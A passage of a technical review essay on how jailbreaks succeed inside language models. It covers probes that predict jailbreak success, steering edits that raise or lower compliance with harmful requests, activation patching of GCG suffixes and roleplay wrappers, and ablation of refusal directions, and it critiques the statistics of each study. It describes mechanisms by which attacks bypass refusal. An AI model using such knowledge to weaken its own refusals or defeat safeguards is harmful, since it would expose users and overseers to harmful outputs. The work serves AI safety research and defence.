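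The probes that read the average over all layers were more than 80% accurate on Ministral and both Llama models, and at least 70% accurate on Gemma and Qwen. Linear and nonlinear probes differed only slightly in accuracy. If success depended mainly on combinations like the exclusive-or described above, the linear probes should have done much worse than the nonlinear ones.

Nonlinear probes looked better than linear ones when the researchers trained a probe on one layer and tested it on another. On Ministral, the nonlinear probe exceeded 80% accuracy for 32.6% of the layer pairs, compared with 16.6% for the linear probe. The difference in average accuracy was much smaller, between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points across the five models. Both kinds of probe worked well on neighbouring layers and transferred better to later layers than to earlier ones.

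The dataset pairs every request with every method, so it would allow matched comparisons, but the published accuracies pool different requests and methods. A probe could reach some of this accuracy by detecting which methods tend to work, as in the example of methods A and B.

Some of the training sets must also have been small. On Llama 3.2 3B, the median method succeeded on 2.33% of requests and the best on 14%, which implies fewer than 900 successes. If the researchers balanced the data by discarding failures, they had fewer than 1,500 training examples, and each hidden state has 3,072 numbers. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, so even a linear probe could have memorised the training data. The accuracy on test attempts is still meaningful, but it doesn't show whether the probe found a signal for success or learned to recognise the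 requests and methods.

### Attack methods the probe has not seen

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes transferred to new attack methods. For each model, they took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Accuracy was often below 50%. The three kinds of probe averaged between 41% and 64% on four of the models, and between 74% and 79% on Ministral, which had no safety fine-tuning. Averaged over all five models, each kind of probe scored between 57% and 61%, so the nonlinear probes had no clear advantage on new methods.

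Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks depend on distinct internal mechanisms rather than one universal direction. They use "universal" only for features simple enough for their probes to find, and they acknowledge that jailbreaks may share a representation that these probes miss.

But accuracy is a poor measure for this test. For nearly every method left out, the test set had 300 attempts, the full number of requests, so it probably kept the method's natural success rate. Suppose a new method succeeds on 30 of 300 requests, and the probe flags 29 of those successes along with 180 of the 270 failures. Its accuracy is 40%, well below chance. Yet 14% of the flagged attempts succeed, compared with 1% of the rest, so the probe contains useful information but its cut-off is wrong for this method.

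A cut-off set on one dataset is often wrong for another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. The researchers had set its cut-off to block 1% of a general set of instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. For jailbreak probes, calculating AUROC separately for each unseen attack method would show whether the ranking fails or only the cut-off.

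A probe with no useful information can also score below chance. If it has learned only to recognise attack methods, and a new method resembles one that usually worked, it will predict success every time. If the new method succeeds on 10% of requests, the probe will be 10% accurate.

Attacks may share a mechanism even if a probe's ranking fails on a new method. A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, so if traces of the attack method are easier to detect than a shared cause of success, the probe will learn the traces and fail on a new method. There is some evidence for shared structure. The classifier trained on outcomes in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* still worked well on unseen kinds of wrapper, and Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one type of jailbreak also reduced the success of other types.

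A fairer test would train the probe on matched pairs of successes and failures within each method, so that recognising the method no longer helps, and then have it rank attempts within a method it has never seen. The test should also hold out whole families of attacks, because several of the 35 methods are variations on the same encoding of the request, and removing only one can leave similar ones in the training set. If a probe trained this way still failed to rank attempts, separate mechanisms would become more plausible. Testing the causal version of the claim also requires an intervention. If an edit derived from one method doesn't affect attacks that use a second method, but an edit derived from the second method does, the two methods probably work differently inside the model.

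### Steering with the gradient of a probe

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the models' behaviour. They steered along the linear probe's weight vector $w$ to increase compliance with harmful requests, and against it to reduce compliance.

A nonlinear probe has no single weight vector, so the researchers used its gradient, which indicates how a small change in each number of the hidden state would change the probe's output. They moved the hidden state a small distance towards a predicted success or a predicted failure, recalculated the gradient at the new point and repeated the process. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient of the score $f$ before the final $\sigma$ is

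$$\nabla_h f = \sum_{j\,:\,(Wh+c)_j>0} v_j\,W_j$$

where $W_j$ is the vector of weights for hidden unit $j$. Only units with a positive input contribute, so the direction depends on the hidden state. In the exclusive-or example, the gradient is (1, 1) when neither part of the prompt is in the rare language and (−1, −1) when both are. No fixed vector could push both of these failures towards success.

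The edits applied to every token of the prompt and the reply at the model's middle layer. The researchers restricted their strength in two ways. The edited model had to score about as well as the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and an automatic check of grammar and sentence structure had to find at least 90% of its replies coherent. They then tested the edited models on 100 plain harmful requests. The table gives the average share of requests that the models complied with:

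| Guide for the edit | Edited to comply more | Edited to comply less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Transformer probe | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| Network with 8 hidden units | 41.0% | 4.8% |

Without an edit, the models complied with 21.0% of the requests. Edits made with the small network nearly doubled that rate when they were meant to raise it and cut it by more than three quarters when they were meant to lower it. Edits made with the linear probe had much smaller effects, and the error bars for the increase overlap with those for the unedited models. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the models for safety on the data they had used for the probes, which reduced compliance to 11.8%.

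Kirch and colleagues argue that the features behind jailbreak success are nonlinear. Their linear and nonlinear probes predicted success about equally well, but under the same limits on capability loss, edits based on the nonlinear probe changed the model's behaviour far more than edits based on the linear one. They infer that the nonlinear probe captured causally relevant structure that the linear probe could not represent. The effect also appeared in Ministral, so they suggest that these features don't depend on safety training.

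### Do the edits reveal how the attacks work?

The experiment shows that edits guided by a jailbreak-success probe can change how often a model complies with harmful requests. It doesn't show that jailbreaks succeed by changing the same feature, because none of the 100 test requests contained an attack. An attack might bypass refusal through one mechanism while the edit suppresses refusal through another. A direct test would rerun successful attack prompts unchanged while applying the edit that reduces compliance, and measure how many attacks of each method still work.

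The probe and the edit also involved different hidden states. The researchers trained the probe on one token's hidden states, averaged over all layers, but the edit changed every token at one layer, including reply tokens, which were not in the probe's training data. A score that predicts success on the training states may measure something else on the edited ones. The researchers also trained probes on the middle layers and edited those same layers, a closer match, but found these probes less robust. They evaluated those edits without the MMLU limit. If the main experiment had isolated a signal at the middle layer, one would expect a probe trained there to guide edits at least as well.

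Their main comparison has no random edit of the same size. The results still give some evidence that the edits did more than disrupt the model generally. The network's edits raised compliance by 20 points in one direction and lowered it by 16 in the other, and general damage would not easily do both. A stricter control for the nonlinear case would be an edit of the same size guided by a network trained on shuffled labels.

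The network's larger effect may come more from its adaptive edits than from nonlinear encoding. The linear method added the same vector to every token's hidden state, while the nonlinear method adjusted the direction and distance for each token. Even if a feature is perfectly linear, pushing some tokens further than others and stopping once they have moved far enough could help. Testing a linear probe that also varies the distance for each token would separate these explanations.

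The network could also move the hidden state along several directions. Every gradient is a combination of its eight weight vectors, so its edits stay within the eight-dimensional space they span. If several linear features affect refusal, an edit that changes more of them could work better even if none of them is nonlinear. The appropriate comparison would be a fixed linear edit along several directions.

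The linear edit may also have been a weak baseline. Kirch and colleagues used the linear probe's weights as the direction, but Sadeghi and Becker found that directions chosen for good probing often steered worse than the difference between class averages. A network that outperforms the probe's weights may therefore not outperform the best linear direction.

The nonlinear method also had more chances to find good settings. In each direction, the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the nonlinear probes and 5 strengths for the linear one. They don't describe a separate set of requests for tuning. If they tuned and tested on the same 100 requests, luck alone could make the best of 24 equally good settings look three or four percentage points better than the best of 5. Most of the 13-point difference in the compliance-raising edits would still be unexplained, although a wider search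 could also have found a better strength for the linear edit. The transformer probes had the same larger search and still raised compliance less than the linear probe did, so neither the number of settings nor an adaptive edit is enough by itself to explain the network's success.

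## Swapping and blocking activations between paired runs

Kirch and colleagues edited hidden states along directions that came from a probe, and they tested the edits on requests that contained no attack. With a matched pair of attacks, one successful and one failed, an experimenter can instead use activations from a real jailbreak. They can copy those activations from the successful run into the failed one, or block their effect in the successful run, without changing either prompt.

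### Two tests on one pair

Suppose attack A gets a model to comply with a request, and attack B, a variant of A, doesn't. The experimenter picks a site in the model, such as the attention output of layer 12 at the last token of the prompt. This procedure tests whether A's activations at that site are sufficient for success:

1. Run A and save its activations at the site.
2. Run B. When the computation reaches the site, replace B's activations with the saved ones and let the later layers proceed normally.
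3. Generate the whole reply and send it to the judge.

If B now succeeds, A's activations were enough to make it succeed, given everything else in run B. That includes the request itself.

To test necessity, the experimenter starts from A and either patches in B's activations at the site or blocks the pathway through it. If A then fails, its success depended on what the site carried.

The sufficiency and necessity tests can give different results. If a site has a redundant copy elsewhere in the model, patching its activation into B can make the jailbreak succeed, even though removing it from A does not make the jailbreak fail. If success needs changes at two sites together, removing either change from A makes the jailbreak fail, but patching only one into B has no effect.

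The usual way to block attention to the attack text also increases attention to the rest of the prompt, because it excludes the attack text before the model normalises the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the last token puts 0.6 on the attack text, 0.3 on the request and 0.1 on everything else. Blocking the attack text raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. A refusal could then come from losing the attack's contribution or from the 2.5-fold increase in attention to a harmful request. Patching in B's activations avoids this problem because the values come from a real run, though there may be no prompt that produces that mixture of A and B.

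### Flip rates

The flip rate is the share of outcomes that an intervention reverses:

$$F_{\text{patch}} = \frac{\text{failures that become successes}}{\text{failures patched}}, \qquad F_{\text{block}} = \frac{\text{successes that become failures}}{\text{successes blocked}}$$

When the experimenter patches B's activations into A, the second formula applies.

Take 100 pairs, each on a different request. The experimenter patches the successful run into the failed one, and the judge labels 62 of the 100 new replies as successes. The flip rate is 62%, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38/100} = 0.049$, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 72%. (This formula fails at the extremes. If all 100 flip, it gives an interval of zero width, while an exact calculation gives 96% to 100%.)

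A control can use activations from another failed attack on the same request. Suppose this placebo patch flips 8 of the 100 failures, of which 6 also flip under the real patch. Then $b = 56$ attempts flip only under the real patch and $c = 2$ only under the placebo. The difference is 54 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{58 - 29.16}}{100} = 0.054$$

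and an interval of about 43 to 65 points.

Random sampling can produce flips without any intervention, so researchers should rerun the unedited attempts under the same settings or use greedy decoding throughout.

The outcome has to be the judge's label for the reply, because the probe's score can change even when the reply doesn't. If a probe reads the last token's hidden state at layer 15 and the experimenter patches that same hidden state, B's probe score becomes exactly A's, and every pair counts as flipped by that score. Patching an earlier layer doesn't guarantee this result, but a change in the probe's score would still show only that the information reaches the hidden state the probe reads.

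### A suffix attack in which correlation and intervention agree

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, studies GCG, an automated attack that appends a short, unreadable string to a harmful request. The researchers combined 1,200 of these suffixes with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A classifier scored every reply from 0 to 1. The researchers counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes, at most 0.35 as failures, and the rest as borderline.

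In these prompts, the request comes first, then the suffix, then the template tokens that open the model's turn. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the suffix can't alter the hidden states of the request. It can influence the reply through the template tokens, from which the model predicts the reply's first word, or directly, because each new token of the reply can attend to the suffix.

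The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the suffix's attention routes one at a time, in all layers. Blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens stopped nearly all the attacks (a flip rate close to 1), while blocking the other routes stopped them only occasionally.

The suffix does more through this route than supply an agreeable first phrase. A reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so blocking could have worked merely by changing the first word. To test this, the researchers forced the reply to begin with neutral tokens or with "Sure", and the flip rate stayed close to 1. When they supplied a full affirmative opening, it was still above 0.6 for most suffixes.

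The researchers tested sufficiency on their 300 matched pairs. In each pair, they replaced the failed attack's attention outputs at the template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful attack. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Extending the patch a few tokens into the reply made somewhat more of them succeed.

This patch transfers the template tokens' hidden states as well as their attention outputs. The template tokens are the same in both prompts, so they enter the first layer as the same vectors. If they also receive the same attention output at every layer, the update rule gives them the same hidden states at every layer. By construction, the patched run therefore has the same probabilities for its first reply token as the successful run. The experiment tests whether the rest of the reply complies while the model can still attend to the failed suffix, and in most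 pairs it did.

The failed run in each pair used either an unsuccessful GCG suffix or random text. The random-text pairs show that the template tokens can carry the effect of an attack, but they can't show why one GCG suffix works and another doesn't.

### The pathway and the dominance score

The correlational evidence concerns a single number, the suffix's dominance. The attention output at the last template token, $y$, is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens and from that token itself. Dominance measures how much of that sum comes from the suffix:

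$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{y_{\text{suffix}} \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix then has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and everything else has 0.25.

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including hand-written instructions to comply. The researchers also averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over a set of requests and compared it with the suffix's generality, its success rate across all 741 requests. At layer 20, where the relationship was among the strongest, the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). For that figure, they measured dominance on ten requests, and 20 others gave similar values. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlation at the layer examined was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. The relationship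 persisted when the researchers measured dominance only on attempts that the model refused, so higher dominance in compliant runs doesn't fully explain it.

Two further experiments changed the signal. Favoring a stronger signal while generating new suffixes raised the suffixes' average success rate on unseen requests in all three models tested. Suppressing the strongest attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model.

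The blocking and patching experiments changed something much broader than the score in the correlation:

| | Blocking and patching | Dominance score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | All template tokens | Last template token |
| Layers | All layers together | One layer in the main correlation |
| Quantity | Everything the suffix sends there | The suffix's share of the attention output |
| Comparison | The same attempt with and without the edit | Different suffixes, averaged over requests |

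Blocking the route from the suffix to the template tokens sets the suffix's dominance to zero, but it removes the direction of the suffix's contribution as well as its size. Two suffixes can both have a dominance of 0.75 while their contributions point in different directions, one towards compliance and the other towards some change of style, and blocking would remove either contribution. The near-total flip rate therefore shows that these attacks need some contribution from the suffix to the template tokens, but it doesn't show that this contribution has to be a large share of the total.

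The correlation is only observational evidence for the narrower claim about size. Better suffixes might be more dominant and also contribute more effective content. One way to separate the two would be to scale up an ineffective suffix's contribution until its dominance matches that of an effective one. If attacks then began to succeed, size would matter in its own right. The paper measured magnitude and left the specific directions to later work. The causal evidence for the pathway is strong, and it makes a causal role for dominance more plausible but does not establish one.

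### Which components carry a roleplay jailbreak

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) patched much smaller sites. They studied prompts that surround a harmful request with a persona, a fictional or professional scenario, and closing instructions about the task and format. Each part is a fixed block of text, so they could add or remove it without changing the rest.

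The parts increased harmful compliance mainly in combination. Averaged over three models, two sets of requests and four wrappers, harmful compliance was 13.9% for plain requests, 19.3% with the scenario alone, 26.4% with the closing instructions alone and 65.8% with both. Persona plus scenario and scenario plus closing instructions had almost the same refusal rate (23.6% and 23.7%), but harmful compliance was 50.5% with the first and 65.8% with the second.

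Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the components responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, using one of the wrappers. To test the scenario, they ran each request with the closing instructions, once with the scenario and once without it. They saved the outputs of selected components at the four tokens that open the model's turn, then swapped them between the two runs. They tested the closing instructions in the same way, with the scenario present throughout. They chose the components on development requests, fixed the choice, and measured the effect on 258 others. The table gives the change in harmful compliance in percentage points, with layers numbered from zero:

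| Part of the wrapper | Component | Output from the run without the part, patched into the run with it | Output from the run with the part, patched into the run without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | Three attention heads in layer 15 | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| Closing instructions | MLP in layer 10 | −33.3 | +10.9 |
| Closing instructions | Three attention heads in layer 12 | −29.5 | +1.2 |

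The 95% interval for the largest reduction was 49.6 to 62.6 points. Random groups of the same number of heads in the same layer reproduced the effect only when they included one of the selected heads.

These figures are net changes over all 258 requests, including those that failed before the edit, so they don't measure the share of successful attacks that the edit stopped. In a companion experiment with the same prompts, the unedited model complied harmfully 71.7% of the time. If the rate was similar here and few failures became successes, replacing the three scenario heads stopped nearly four in five of the successful attacks.

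For every component, removing the effect worked better than adding it. The attacks depended heavily on the scenario heads, but those heads reproduced only part of the scenario's effect by themselves. The layer 12 heads were a more extreme case, because patching them into the run without the closing instructions did almost nothing.

The study found no causal chain linking the components for the closing instructions. On 32 requests, replacing the MLP reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 points, replacing the layer 12 heads reduced it by 34.4, and replacing both reduced it by 53.1. The joint effect is smaller than the sum, so the two effects overlap. But when the researchers replaced the MLP and held the heads at their original outputs, the MLP's effect did not weaken. They therefore claim that the components have a combined influence, but do not claim a particular pathway.

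They also tried to find out what the scenario heads respond to. Swapping head outputs between instructions to carry out an activity and instructions to analyse it changed compliance, but so did swapping them between different wordings of the analysis instruction. Even a strong causal effect therefore doesn't establish what a head represents.

The study also reports a correlational signal, the internal contrast between harmful and benign requests, measured relative to its strength without the wrapper. At the start of the model's turn, this contrast was 0.09 to 0.14 when the wrapper had removed a refusal and 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused. Over the tokens of the request, it stayed near 0.75 to 0.80 where refusal had disappeared. The architecture explains part of this difference between positions, because instructions placed after a request can't affect the request's hidden states.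 As with dominance, patching the heads doesn't show that this contrast mediates the effect, which Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

Judging errors are unlikely to explain the main reductions. An automated judge supplied the labels, without a representative human audit, but at least 145 of the 516 labels behind the 56.2-point reduction would have to be wrong to erase it. Three wrong labels would be enough to erase the 1.2-point increase. A bigger concern is that the test set was not fully independent, because 230 of its 258 requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project.

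It is also unclear how selective the replacements are. Before any edit, benign requests with the same scenario and closing instructions got a useful reply only 14.3% of the time, so there was little helpfulness for an edit to reduce. In the four-model steering experiments, shifting hidden states to undo the scenario's effect also raised refusals of benign requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

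### Searching for the smallest change that restores refusal

Averages over many attacks can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents LOCA, a method for explaining why an individual jailbreak worked. LOCA compares a successful jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, which the model refused, and looks for a few internal changes that make the jailbreak fail.

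LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often attach a meaning to such a direction by looking at the text on which it is most active. For a direction $v$ of length one, LOCA replaces only the part of the jailbreak's hidden state that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{jailbreak}} + \big((h_{\text{plain}} - h_{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

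LOCA uses the model's gradients to estimate which token and direction to patch to bring the prediction for the first reply token closest to the prediction for the plain request. It makes that patch, recalculates the estimates, and repeats this up to 20 times. Because the two prompts differ in length, LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until the lengths match.

The attacks came from the 35 methods collected by Kirch and colleagues. On Llama 3.1 8B, 225 pairs qualified, though a caption in the paper suggests that the main comparison used 50. LOCA needed six to eight patches on average in that model's early layers. It needed about nine on Gemma 3 27B from layer 36 onwards, ten on Qwen3 8B at layer 22, and twelve on Gemma 2 2B at layer 10. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, often failed even after 20 patches.

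These counts rest on a weak outcome measure. Kumar and Ahuja count refusal as restored when the first token of the reply matches the first token of the original refusal. But some jailbroken replies open with a refusal and then comply, and in 10% of the eligible Llama pairs, the refusal and the successful jailbreak already began with the same word. When a judge graded full replies for 50 attacks on Llama, LOCA stopped more of them than the other two methods, but this was after all 20 patches. Six to eight patches is therefore the number needed to change the first token, and stopping harmful compliance could take more.

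LOCA's "minimal" set of patches may not be the smallest, because LOCA picks the patch that looks best at each step and could miss a smaller set whose patches work only in combination.

In one example, the jailbreak included a claim that Llama was running in a special developer mode, and two patches in layer 11 restored the refusal token. One strengthened a direction active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction active on requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. In layer 3, restoring the token took five patches, and the last one strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted that direction.

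In a control experiment, matching the jailbreak's tokens to random tokens of the plain request worked about as well as matching them in order, which raises doubts about how specific such explanations are. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a refused request may carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA may often be restoring a general sign of harmfulness rather than undoing something peculiar to one jailbreak. The search also chooses among tens of millions of possible patches at each step, since the direction numbers in the example go above 125,000 and the prompt has hundreds of tokens. A useful comparison would take the replacement values from an unrelated refused request. If the search restored refusal just as quickly, we would learn little about the original pair from the resulting explanation.

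### How patching can mislead

A patch transfers everything encoded in the activations it copies. If an experimenter replaces every hidden state in the failed run with those from the successful run, the model will reproduce the successful reply exactly, but the experimenter will learn nothing about its cause. Patching only the template tokens, in all layers, transfers less, but it still includes whatever those tokens encode about tone, format and the opening words, as well as anything related to refusal. A high flip rate from a large patch shows only that the cause lies somewhere in the patched activations.

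Patching in activations from a successful attack on a different request helps to identify what the patch transfers. If the model then answers the other request, the patch has carried over the topic. The judge should therefore compare the reply with the request in the patched run, since harmful text about something else isn't a success for that attempt.

Narrowing the patch to a single direction introduces a new problem, even though it seems to solve the previous one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that was inactive in both runs. For example, an activation might have two components. The first differs between successful and failed attacks, but no later layer uses it. The second is zero in both kinds of run, but would cause compliance if raised. The activation is (1, 0) in the successful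 run and (−1, 0) in the failed run.

Now patch from success to failure along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The two runs have projections of $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ onto $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$ to the failed run:

$$(-1,\ 0) + (1,\ 1) = (0,\ 1)$$

The second component is now 1, and the model complies. Neither attack had changed that component, so the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that $v$ carries the jailbreak's effect. The runs differ along $v$ only because of a component that has no effect, and the patch applied that difference to a component the attack never used. Patching both components together would have given (1, 0) and left the model's behavior unchanged.

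Makelov and colleagues found this in real models. When a model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, a direction in one MLP layer appeared to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect in experiments on factual recall. The risk is greatest when an optimiser searches for whichever direction changes the output most, because it can find directions like $v$.

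The example can also be described as two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel, with the patch disturbing one of them. The direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ also differs between the two runs, and moving the failed run's activation to the successful run's value along it would lower the second component by exactly as much as $v$ raises it. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible as a general account. Their results suggest that a direction like $v$ probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a feature, and they doubt that models contain so many cancelling pairs. Both sides agree that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about whether the direction is part of the model's normal computation.

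In the same names task, they also found a direction that does represent the position information, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They therefore don't conclude that patching along directions is unsound. They argue that patching the hidden state passed between layers is less prone to the illusion than patching inside an MLP.

LOCA patches that hidden state and chooses directions from a fixed dictionary instead of constructing them freely, which should lower the risk, but it still selects patches by their estimated effect on the output. A simple check would be to patch the whole hidden state at the tokens LOCA selected. If a patch along one direction restores refusal and the whole-state patch doesn't, the direction may be acting through an inactive pathway, or the rest of the hidden state may be counteracting it. The roleplay study and the suffix study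 replaced whole component outputs, so this illusion doesn't affect their patching results.

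## Adding or removing a direction, and what a failed ablation shows

Patching needs a second run to copy from. An experimenter who already has a direction, such as a probe's weights or a mean difference, can test it without a second run by adding it to the hidden state or removing it. Both edits take one line of arithmetic, but their results are easy to misread, especially when an edit has no effect.

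### How the two edits differ

For a direction $\hat r$ of length one, the steering and ablation formulas become

$$h_{\text{add}} = h + \alpha\,\hat r, \qquad h_{\text{remove}} = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

If $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $h = (5,\ 5)$, the projection $h\cdot\hat r$ is 7. Adding $\alpha\hat r$ to $h$ with $\alpha = -4$ gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. Removing the direction from $h$ gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.

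Adding a direction shifts every hidden state by the same amount, including those of harmless prompts. Removing it subtracts each hidden state's own projection onto the direction, so some prompts change a lot and others hardly at all. However, a projection of zero may not be neutral. If the average projection is 3 for harmless requests and 7 for harmful ones, removal sets both to zero, which may be lower than the model normally produces. Subtracting $(h\cdot\hat r - 3)\,\hat r$ instead would set every request's projection to the harmless average.

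### The refusal direction

The standard example of this kind of experiment uses the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) reuse the procedure in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. For each layer, they take the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the final token. They then remove each layer's direction in turn on held-out requests and keep the one whose removal produces the most compliance. The best direction came from layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B.

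Arditi and colleagues found that removing one such direction was enough to make several safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on that direction, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because an attack could get past refusal while leaving the direction intact. The last step of the procedure is also to choose the layer for its effect on compliance, so researchers should measure the size of that effect on requests they didn't use to choose the layer.

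Zhao and colleagues later found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones mixes the two. Prakash and colleagues cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who trace refusal to spatial structures more complex than a single direction.

The refusal direction may also be a poor detector. The preprint *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) used the projection onto it to separate refused harmful prompts from benign ones, and the AUROC was close to chance (0.546 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.453 on Qwen3 8B). Noisy labels may explain some of this. The Gemma model was a base model, without chat training, and two of the judges disagreed on about 14% of its refusal labels. If the result holds up, a direction can steer a model well even though it detects poorly, which is the reverse of a probe that detects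 well and steers badly.

### Controls for an edit

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Random vector of equal length | Any edit of this size changes the outcome |
| Several strengths | The effect appears at one lucky setting |
| Both signs | General damage, which pushes the outcome the same way in both directions |
| Coherence of the replies | The judge is labelling gibberish |
| Capability test | The model has lost the knowledge it needs to comply |
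| Harmless requests | The edited model refuses everything |

In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. Adding a random vector as long as the tested one therefore moves the hidden state just as far but typically moves the signal less than 2% as much. Removal needs a different control because projecting out a random direction takes away a component only about 1/64 as long as the hidden state. The tested direction's component may be much longer, so the random edit should be scaled up to match.

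In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control on factual correctness. They trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and added its direction at every token in one layer, at strengths from −5 to +5. On 617 held-out questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2 7B had an error rate of 56% without an edit, 61% at −5 and 52% at +5, a total change of 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes. Over the same range of strengths, a random direction changed the error rate by −0.8 points, and a random direction made orthogonal to the learned one changed it by −0.3 points.

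The error rate changed steadily with strength and fell at one end, which general damage would not easily produce. But a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the learned one, so the random and perpendicular controls are nearly the same test. Both are also fairly weak, because most random vectors have little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* found that only about 1% of dimensions influence it substantially. A direction for an unrelated concept, or a probe trained on shuffled labels, would be a stricter test.

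Cho and colleagues also removed the correctness direction. In five models, this lowered a probe's AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51, and they conclude that the direction is necessary for detection. The test measured the probe's score, so it doesn't show whether the models answered worse.

Detecting a signal, steering with it and removing it therefore need separate tests. Successful removal also doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses. Cho and colleagues note that removing a single direction is enough in principle to stop a linear probe from detecting a two-valued label, even if the underlying mechanism has eight dimensions.

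### One vector against many kinds of attack

In the peer-reviewed conference paper *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested whether a vector from one kind of jailbreak affects the others. They started with 26 kinds of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and seven models. For each kind that worked well on a model, they calculated the difference between the hidden states at the last token of the instruction with and without the jailbreak, and averaged it over 282 requests. They scaled the resulting vectors to equal length and, while the model answered, subtracted one of them from the hidden state at every token in a single middle layer.

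They tested each vector on attacks that had already succeeded, usually 20 of each kind. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, average success fell from 100% to at most 14%, whichever kind of jailbreak the vector came from. A random vector of equal length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. An arbitrary disturbance therefore stopped roughly a third of the attacks, an effect that would have been attributed to the jailbreak vectors without this control. The random vectors sometimes produced answers that no longer addressed the question, whereas most jailbreak vectors led to a plain refusal. Three Llama models gave similar results on smaller samples.

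The edits lowered MMLU scores by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen, where the vectors had stopped nearly every attack. MMLU is a weak check on whether the edited models refuse too much, because it contains few questions that a model might mistake for harmful requests. The steering experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues showed that excessive refusal is a serious risk.

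Ball and colleagues concluded that different kinds of jailbreak may share an internal mechanism. Kirch and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite after their probes failed on attack methods absent from the training data. The two studies used different models and attacks, but both results could hold even for the same models and attacks.

Suppose one attack hides the harm in a request, and another leaves the harm visible but weakens refusal. A probe trained on the first attack may not detect the second. Subtracting a jailbreak vector could still stop both, because it moves the model towards its state for a plain harmful request, which it refuses. The vectors' transfer shows that one edit can restore refusal across many attacks, which is useful for a defence, but the attacks may still have weakened refusal in different ways. The vectors also come from comparing attacked requests with plain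 ones, so they don't isolate what separates a successful attack from a failed one.

Ball and colleagues then examined one possible shared mechanism, a weaker internal representation of harm. They built a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. In most models, successful jailbreaks lowered the hidden state's similarity to this direction. When the researchers removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors stopped fewer attacks. Average attack success under steering rose from 2% to 48% in Vicuna 13B and from near zero to 30% in Qwen, but only from 4.5% to 6.6% in MPT. The published figures for two of the Llama models are identical to two decimals, including the standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error. In most of the models, then, much but not all of the vectors' effect came from their harmfulness component.

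Yet the size of the reduction didn't clearly track how well a jailbreak worked. The "poems" type was one of the two that lowered harmfulness the most, but it succeeded on only 30% to 63% of requests. Another type lowered it less in Qwen and succeeded on 96%. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, by contrast, a low harmfulness score did predict which wrapped requests would succeed on Llama 3.1 8B. Ball and colleagues, however, compared averages for whole types of jailbreak, using only successful attempts, so they didn't test whether successes and failures of the same type differ in harmfulness. Their result shows that a quantity with decent causal evidence can still be a poor guide to which type of attack works best.

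### A correlation followed by four failed ablations

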